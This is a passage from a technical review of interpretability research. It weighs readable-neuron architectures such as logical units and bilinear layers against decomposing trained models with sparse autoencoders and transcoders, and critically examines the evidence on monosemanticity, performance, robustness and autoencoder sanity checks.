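In the final version, each unit also learns its own mixture of the logical operation and a GELU. In this model, Oskin classed 78 per cent of the MLP values $A$ and $B$, and 50 per cent of the attention value channels, as crisp and contextual, meaning that more than half of a value's readings lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. The model again has 125 million parameters and trained for one pass over web text.

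The variance test behind these percentages uses the same threshold that training enforces, so training pushes the values to pass it. Most pass by a small margin, and the percentages can swing by tens of points between training checkpoints. The test is also lenient. A value that is 0.05 on 94 per cent of tokens and 0.3 on the rest would pass without ever coming close to 1. The percentages also describe only $A$ and $B$, while the unit's output mixes the logical operation with some GELU. The logical operation's weight in that mixture averages 0.81 and exceeds 0.9 in only a fifth of units.

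Oskin describes the model's quality as level with the GELU baseline, which is fair for BLiMP (80.9 per cent against 80.7), but the model did worse on LAMBADA, with accuracy of 23.2 per cent against 25.4 and perplexity of 143 against 109. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, later trained the baseline from eight random seeds, and the five runs that converged scored between 24.8 and 27.4 per cent on LAMBADA. The logical model's accuracy is slightly below that range, so a small loss of quality seems more likely than none.

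The three runs that failed to converge had perplexities between 21.6 and 39.5, yet they scored higher than the good runs on a test of how well a unit's weights reveal which inputs drive it. A damaged model can look more readable, so even a modest loss of quality matters when judging a gain in readability. The same paper finds that a unit's inputs also become much easier to read when a plain sigmoid or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) replaces GELU. Some of the benefit may therefore come from an activation function that always rises with its input, rather than from the logical operations.

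### More local edits

If a unit detects one thing cleanly, changing its output should affect the model only where that thing occurs. Oskin tested this by adding a chosen token's direction to a unit's output weights, which raises that token's score wherever the unit fires. Oskin then scaled the edits to equal strength and measured how much predictions changed at positions where the unit does not fire.

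In the first three of the 12 layers, the logical units were hardly better than GELU neurons. The unwanted change was 184 times smaller in the seventh to ninth layers and 52 times smaller in the last three. The set-up partly explains these ratios, because a unit that is close to 0 where it is off contributes little there. Across all positions, the two kinds of edit changed predictions by similar amounts (0.019 and 0.026), so the logical units concentrate the change where they fire but don't reduce it much overall.

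Oskin also installed a new conjunction by setting one unit's two inputs to directions for "king" and "France". The unit's output reached 0.35 in texts that mentioned both and stayed at zero in texts that mentioned only one or neither. Having two inputs makes this convenient, but a GELU neuron with a suitable threshold can also approximate a conjunction, so Oskin goes too far in saying that it cannot represent one.

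### Does crisp mean monosemantic?

The design does not require a crisp unit to have one meaning. $A$ is still a weighted sum passed through a fixed function, and a value that jumps to 1 for cats and for cars is as crisp as one that jumps only for cats. In the attention experiments, about half of the crisp channels that Oskin examined were easy to interpret. One of these fired on words for people, such as "everyone", "users" and "politicians". A channel from the other half fired on "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

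The final model shows a similar gap. Although 78 per cent of its MLP values passed the crispness test, only 39 per cent of its MLP units promoted a recognisable category of words when Oskin multiplied their output weights by the matrix that scores next tokens. Middle layers represent information in different coordinates from the last layer, so Oskin also fitted a linear correction for each layer, which raised the figure to 65 per cent. The remaining third promoted no recognisable category under either method. A recognisable category is also weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning, because several unrelated inputs could make it promote the same words.

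Although the logical form shows how a unit combines its two inputs, abstract concepts remained spread over many units. To measure this, Oskin removed all the output of a layer's "A and B" units, then restored only its $r$ most important directions. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95 per cent of the lost performance, because many units were near-copies of one another. In the tenth and eleventh layers, the same recovery took about 256 directions. Single units in the eleventh layer still detected newlines perfectly and digits almost perfectly, but a signal for clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units, and none reproduced it alone.

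In a further experiment, Oskin penalised correlations between the values, which made the units easier to edit but harder to interpret. The number of units one had to edit to change a typical concept fell from 562 to one, with no visible loss of quality. But the share of crisp, contextual values fell from 78 to 62 per cent, and describing what drives a unit took about 15 ingredients instead of two.

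### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer also multiplies two readings of the input, but without sigmoids or any other elementwise nonlinearity:

$$h = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad y = P h.$$

A bilinear layer is the gated MLP layer of recent language models with its activation function removed. Lee Sharkey proposed it for interpretability in 2023, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) first broke such layers down into eigenvectors. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed the method and tested it on images and text.

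The analysis begins with an output direction $u$ that has a known meaning, such as the score for the digit 5. If neuron $a$ writes to that direction with weight $c_a$, the layer's contribution to it is

$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^{\mathsf T} Q\, x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\sum_a c_a\,(w_a v_a^{\mathsf T} + v_a w_a^{\mathsf T}).$$

The matrix $Q$ lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Because it is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

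$$x^{\mathsf T} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

The contribution is now a sum of terms, each of which depends on one direction in the input. Because there is no activation function, this decomposition is exact for every input and requires no data.

For a layer that computes $x_1 x_2$, the eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$:

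$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

If only $x_1$ is 1, the two terms cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. A pair of large eigenvalues with opposite signs can therefore indicate an "and".

In classifiers of handwritten digits, only a few of up to 512 eigenvalues per digit were large. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its top stroke and its lower curve, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In a stricter test, the network had learned a hidden rule to answer "true" for images similar to one particular "1" or to its photographic negative. Its weights contained one dominant eigenvector, which resembled that "1". A single direction covers both cases because squaring removes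 the difference in sign between them. The readable eigenvectors depended on training with noisy images, and without the noise, some eigenvectors picked out stray pixels at the edges.

For language models, Pearce and colleagues had to take the input and output directions from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they traced a feature that promotes positive words when a negation appears with a negative sentiment. Its two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, a pattern that corresponds to a logical "and". The sum of the two corresponding terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The correlation was 0.76 at large activations. The example was hand-picked, but in models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

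That figure depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one test, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. The simple structure therefore depends on the autoencoder's training as well as on the bilinear weights.

Removing the nonlinearity has little effect on loss at small scale. When trained on the same data, a bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a model using SwiGLU, the usual gated layer. With the same training time, the two losses were practically equal. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually making its activation function linear during fine-tuning. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

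### Giving up the neuron

The eigenvector analysis does not require interpreting individual neurons. One neuron can compute $x_1x_2$ directly, or two neurons can compute $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, which give the same result with output weights of $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$. Each neuron in the second network responds to either input alone and would look polysemantic if the inputs were unrelated, while the neuron in the first network responds only to the combination. Both networks have the same $Q$ and compute the same function, so whether the neurons are polysemantic here depends on how training happened to divide $Q$ among them.

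Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use this idea to measure similarity between networks. Their measure compares the functions that the weights define, so it gives the same result whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or many. In one test, they trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. The measure detected the change from the weights alone, while comparing outputs on clean images did not. The method requires networks made entirely of multiplications and linear maps, including in their attention layers. The largest language model they tested had two layers.

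Replacing neurons with eigenvectors does not guarantee single meanings. The eigenvectors of each matrix are perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap, so the two can't match exactly. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for sparse, overlapping directions in the weights instead. In deeper models, the method also needs meaningful output directions to start from. If these come from a sparse autoencoder, the analysis of the weights is still exact, but the choice of what to analyse depends on a second trained network and its data.

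## Costs, benefits and the alternative of decomposing a trained model

The architectures that make neurons most readable tend to have a higher loss or to need more neurons or computation. This may be a fault of these designs, or networks may perform better when their neurons are polysemantic. Many researchers avoid this trade-off by keeping the standard architecture and fitting a second, more readable network to the trained model.

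### Do monosemantic neurons hold models back?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. They started from neurons that respond to French text in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. Switching off such a neuron harms a small model's predictions on French far more than a large model's. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study of these neurons in which the loss rose by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. But a large model may have several monosemantic neurons for French, in which case switching one off would have little effect.

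To test the idea by intervention, Wang and colleagues needed a score they could compute during training. For a neuron with value $z$, mean $\bar z$ and variance $S^2$, they used

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

This measures how unusual the value is, not how many meanings the neuron has. An on-off neuron that fires on 1 per cent of inputs scores 99 whenever it fires, whether those inputs are all cats or half cats and half cars.

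To inhibit a high-scoring neuron, Wang and colleagues flip the sign of its value and add a constant, so that raising the result during training lowers the neuron's own value. Suppose a neuron has the value 7 on pictures of cats and 1 on average. Later layers then receive $-7 + 8 = 1$ for a cat. If recognising the cat requires a higher value, the gradient pushes the 1 up to, say, 2, which lowers the neuron's own value to 6. Adding −6 without flipping the sign would also give later layers 1, but raising that to 2 would increase the neuron's own value to 8.

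They applied this to the single highest-scoring neuron in each batch while fine-tuning BERT, a language model, and Swin-B, an image classifier. They also measured how one update changed the score in Swin-B:

| Method | Change in score | BERT, average on GLUE | Swin-B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −0.003% | 79.6 | 85.1 |
| Replace value with the mean, no gradient | +0.017% | 79.6 | 84.6 |
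| Add a constant | +0.044% | 79.8 | 85.1 |
| Flip the sign | −0.013% | 80.2 | 85.1 |

With tuned settings, the last row rises to 80.5 and 85.2. Most of the untuned gain on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, comes from two of its nine scores, and one of those rose almost as much when the researchers added a constant. In Swin-B, adding a constant raised the score and flipping the sign lowered it, but accuracy was the same in both cases. The training method may help a little, but these results are weak evidence that it does so by making neurons less monosemantic. Blanking out a neuron the network relies on could work like dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons so the network does not depend on any one of them.

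A follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025), did include dropout as a comparison. The team trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps. They added a penalty on the highest-scoring 2 per cent of units in two middle layers. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy on three sets of questions was on average 2.0 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training and 1.3 per cent higher than with dropout. At 410 million parameters, dropout did as well as the penalty.

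The gains on ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, mean little because every model scored between 16 and 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. With five examples in the prompt, the largest model's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell slightly. The penalised units were outputs of whole transformer blocks. These are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the experiment provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

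The follow-up also reports that the score falls steadily as Pythia models grow. This is a correlation, and it depends on broad labels such as "German". Larger SoLU models had neurons for individual German words, and such a neuron would stand out less on German text as a whole, despite being more specific. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent trend with a different measure, based on a neuron's input weights and bias. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model scored higher than the 6.9-billion model, but the 1-billion model scored lower than the 1.4-billion model.

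### More neurons, the same number of weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, changed the number of neurons directly while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Their main task is to evaluate a formula with eight clauses of four inputs each, which is true if all the inputs in at least one clause are true. They trained a network with eight neurons, then split each neuron in two and gave each half a different set of inputs. They pruned the smallest weights to offset the extra output connections and continued training.

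Accuracy was 78.7 per cent without the split and 99.4 per cent when the split kept the inputs of each clause together. Splitting this way requires knowing which inputs belong together, which nobody knows for a real task. Random splits still reached 88.7 per cent.

Random splits can help because they keep the inputs of one clause together far more often than they keep the inputs of two clauses together. If each input goes to either half at random, the four inputs of one clause land in the same half with probability $2 \times (\tfrac12)^4 = \tfrac18$, and all eight inputs of two clauses do so with probability $2 \times (\tfrac12)^8 = \tfrac1{128}$. With many neurons, each clause therefore keeps some detectors while most collisions disappear. With only eight neurons, some clauses probably lose all their detectors, which may be why random splits did worse.

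The experiment shows that adding neurons caused the improvement. It is reasonable to infer that the added neurons helped by reducing mixing, because measures of mixing fell as accuracy rose and the gains were generally largest when there were many clauses per neuron. Image classifiers also improved, but Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

This may be consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings, because forcing neurons to specialise when there are too few can harm performance, while adding neurons removes the reason to share them. Whether less mixing harms performance therefore depends on what else changes in the model.

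### Noisy labels and preference training

Clean features might have benefits that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared three sets of features for classifying images into 100 categories. One came from an ordinary network. Another came from a network whose outputs could not be negative, which leaves most of them at zero on any given image. The third came from a sparse autoencoder fitted to the ordinary network. They then trained a linear classifier on each, after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones:

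| Features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

Even with 90 per cent of labels wrong, the right label is about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one, so a classifier that does not easily memorise individual images can still learn. The cleaner features were also more robust when the researchers added noise to the images. When they fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the training data, the non-negative version was 3.9 points more accurate on new images, although it fitted the training images less well.

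These interventions change more than the number of meanings per unit. Rotating a set of features mixes them all together, but a linear classifier trained by ordinary gradient descent can rotate its weights to match and give the same predictions. Having one meaning per unit therefore can't in itself explain the advantage. Sparse or non-negative features are a more likely cause, and comparing them with a rotated copy would help confirm this.

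Yan and colleagues make a similar case for preference training, which teaches a language model to favour the answers people prefer. They found that a common method, direct preference optimisation, makes a model's activations on different inputs less alike, which they treat as a sign of monosemanticity. They then added a penalty for correlated activations and report that preference training worked better.

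The change during ordinary preference training is only a correlation, so it does not show that less similar activations made the answers better. The added penalty is an intervention, but it targets a doubtful proxy for monosemanticity, one minus the cosine similarity between activations. Rotating all the activations leaves every cosine unchanged, so a layer whose neurons each represent one feature would get the same score as a rotated version whose neurons each mix many features.

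### Superposition and adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Overlapping features could make this easier, because many small changes to the input can add up to a large error in the value read for one feature. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

Shi and colleagues review an analysis by Stevinson and colleagues that shows how this works in a simple classifier. The network maps an input $x$ to $h = Ex$ and gives class $i$ the score $w_i \cdot h$. A small change $\delta$ to the input raises the score of class $a$ relative to class $b$ by

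$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot E\delta = g\cdot\delta, \qquad g = E^{\mathsf T}(w_a - w_b).$$

For a given size of change, the most effective attack points along $g$.

For example, five classes can be arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, with one input feature per class pointing in the same direction as the class. For an attack that turns class 0 into class 1, $g$ is $(-0.69,\ 0.69,\ 1.12,\ 0,\ -1.12)$. The largest changes are to the features of classes 2 and 4, which are neither the source nor the target of the attack. On an input where only feature 0 is present, at strength 1, a change of length 0.37 is enough to raise the score of class 1 to that of class 0. If each class had its own dimension, the change would need a length of 0.71 and would involve only features 0 and 1.

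In controlled tests, Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks from gradient search pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the features became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is causal evidence that superposition can produce the vulnerability, at least in small synthetic networks.

The evidence for larger networks is correlational and mixed. In image classifiers, the attacks resembled the pattern of interference more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer before the output. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of robust image classifiers more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features with a different method and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust.

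The attack depends only on the angles between features, so rotating the whole layer changes how polysemantic the neurons are without making the network any safer, and none of this is an argument for monosemantic neurons as such. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that changing highly polysemantic neurons in two small language models shifted the output more than changing other neurons did, but this comparison does not show what removing the polysemanticity would do.

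### Why researchers turned to decomposition

The case for changing the architecture weakened after SoLU, which seemed to hide mixed features instead of removing them. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues concluded that no architecture could make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic, and they turned to sparse autoencoders, which can have many more units than the layer they decompose. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, which is too few if features outnumber dimensions. Researchers can also decompose an existing model without affecting its performance.

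A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector $h$ by $\hat h$, where

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c.$$

The entries of $z$ are called latents, and most of them are zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction that one latent represents. A transcoder has the same form but predicts the output of an MLP layer from the layer's input.

Decomposing one layer of a trained model takes a modest amount of computation, but decomposing a whole model takes a large amount. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on a single GPU to train each autoencoder for one layer of a small open model. Shi and colleagues report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over 20 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3. Only people who want to study the model need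 to do this extra computation, whereas a wider architecture requires more computation for every token the model processes.

The more serious cost is in fidelity, because the copy is never exact. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of activation variance that an autoencoder with $n$ latents fails to explain follows

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

The formula gives 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million, and would never give less than 18.6 per cent, however many latents were used. That lower limit is an extrapolation, and nobody has established why it exists.

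Whatever a decomposition fails to reproduce matters when researchers trace a computation through several layers. Ameisen and colleagues built a readable copy of an 18-layer model from transcoders and added "error nodes" for everything the transcoders failed to reproduce. With their best transcoders, 39 per cent of the influence flowing from input to output passed through at least one error node. The copy also reused the original model's attention patterns, so it did not explain why the model moved information from one token to another. Anthropic researchers who applied this kind of analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

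In a purpose-built architecture, the readable units are part of the model itself, so there is no error term. However, the model must be trained that way from the start, usually with more neurons or more computation. Researchers have already decomposed commercial models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of about 12 million working latents, and GPT-4, with one of 16 million latents. The evidence on purpose-built architectures comes from research models. Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models with up to about 50 billion parameters, but the Sparse Transformer has only five layers and was trained on children's stories.

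A compromise is to rebuild the polysemantic neurons of a trained network. *DUNE* (2026) sorts the inputs that activate a neuron into clusters and replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster. If an incoming connection clearly matters more to some subunits, only those subunits keep it. Otherwise, all the subunits share its weight equally. The method aims to preserve the network's behaviour without retraining it or replacing it with an inexact copy. However, it can separate only the meanings that appear in the clusters.

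### Testing decompositions against known neurons

Researchers can rarely test whether a decomposition finds a model's real units, but they can with the Sparse Transformer because the vectors that add up to its MLP output are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on its middle layer. Each had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same numbers as the layer itself.

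They matched each real neuron to the latent with the most similar output vector, then averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. Matching each neuron to the best of 8,192 random directions would give about 0.24 if the vectors were evenly spread, so the autoencoder's score was about half as far above chance as the transcoder's. The transcoder also reproduced the layer's output with about a quarter of the autoencoder's error.

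This is surprising because the autoencoder has the easier task. Its input is the vector it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to compute that vector from the layer's input. The transcoder might have had an unfair advantage because it has the same form as the layer, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with different numbers of active latents and different rules for choosing them. The transcoder still outperformed the autoencoder every time.

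An autoencoder can learn a false set of directions because that set may give a sparser description of the data than the true one. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "mammal" as perpendicular directions, and every dog is also a mammal. An autoencoder that learns the true directions needs two active latents for a dog, each at strength 1. Another autoencoder can merge the two directions into a single "dog" latent with strength 1.41 and keep its "mammal" latent for other mammals. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second uses fewer active latents for dogs and has a lower L1 penalty. Shi and colleagues describe a real case in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because another latent covered that word instead.

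A transcoder has to predict when each vector will appear from a different input, which leaves less room for such shortcuts. Its results are still far from perfect, since a vector with a cosine of 0.709 to its target has only half its squared length in the target's direction. The test covers one layer of one small model. Studies of ordinary models disagree about which method reproduces a layer's output more accurately. One found that transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders in GPT-2 and Pythia, while the Gemma Scope team found that they did worse in Gemma 2 2B.

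### How much do autoencoders learn?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raises a more basic doubt. Korznikov, Galichin and their colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, along with versions in which they kept some of the weights random. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point. The constrained autoencoders scored nearly as well as the ordinary ones:

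| Test | Constrained | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| AutoInterp score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If these tests measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's features, the constrained versions should have done much worse.

Latents that stay "near random" can still learn more than the phrase suggests, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the latents could move a long way towards real features. The rest of the autoencoder also trained freely. The version with completely fixed directions is a stricter test, and it also remained competitive.

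Tests with known answers separate good autoencoders from bad ones more clearly. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, which used a strict top-k rule, recovered 43 per cent. Shi and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which the best autoencoders scored 0.48 at detecting facts about the board, compared with 0.11 for autoencoders fitted to an untrained model. They also note that autoencoders with fixed random directions did much worse at controlling a model's behaviour on one grammatical task.

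Autoencoders do learn something about the model, but a high AutoInterp score is weak evidence of this. The same caution applies to neuron scores. The Sparse Transformer's score of 0.866 is about the same as the constrained autoencoders' scores. A similar control, with part of each MLP layer fixed at random values, would show how much of the Sparse Transformer's score comes from sparsity alone.

### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

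If every neuron in a large model had one meaning and an accurate label, a list of those meanings would help researchers find out what the model represents, but it would not explain how the model reaches an answer. The list would have about 460,000 entries for the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards.

Individual units can also be too fine-grained to reveal a rule. Researchers at Anthropic found that, in one language model, transcoders represent addition with a separate latent for each sum, like entries in a table. Someone could label every latent correctly and still not know how the model adds in general. The researchers suggested describing such computations as a small number of linear maps, each applied to some of the inputs, but the method is still preliminary.

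The connections between clean neurons can be hard to read as well. The strength of the connection from neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$, through the residual stream, is the inner product of the first one's output vector and the second one's input vector:

$$w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i .$$

Between two layers of the Sparse Transformer there are 67 million such pairs. Since 8,192 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a stream of 256 dimensions, most pairs have some connection, whether or not it is useful. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.06 or -0.06. Shi and colleagues cite a report by Olah and colleagues in which useful and accidental connections overlapped in size for one feature of a small language model, so no simple cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues say they have low confidence in the report. If the report is right,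 single-meaning neurons would solve only part of the problem, because the superposition that makes connections hard to read is in the residual stream.

Some researchers break up the weights instead of the activations. They look for simple components that add up to the trained weights, with only a few that matter on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters and found about 7,000 components in use, regardless of how many they allowed. Unlike MLP neurons, the components can also describe what attention layers do. But an adversarial search found combinations of components that the method had marked as unimportant whose removal drastically changed the model's output.
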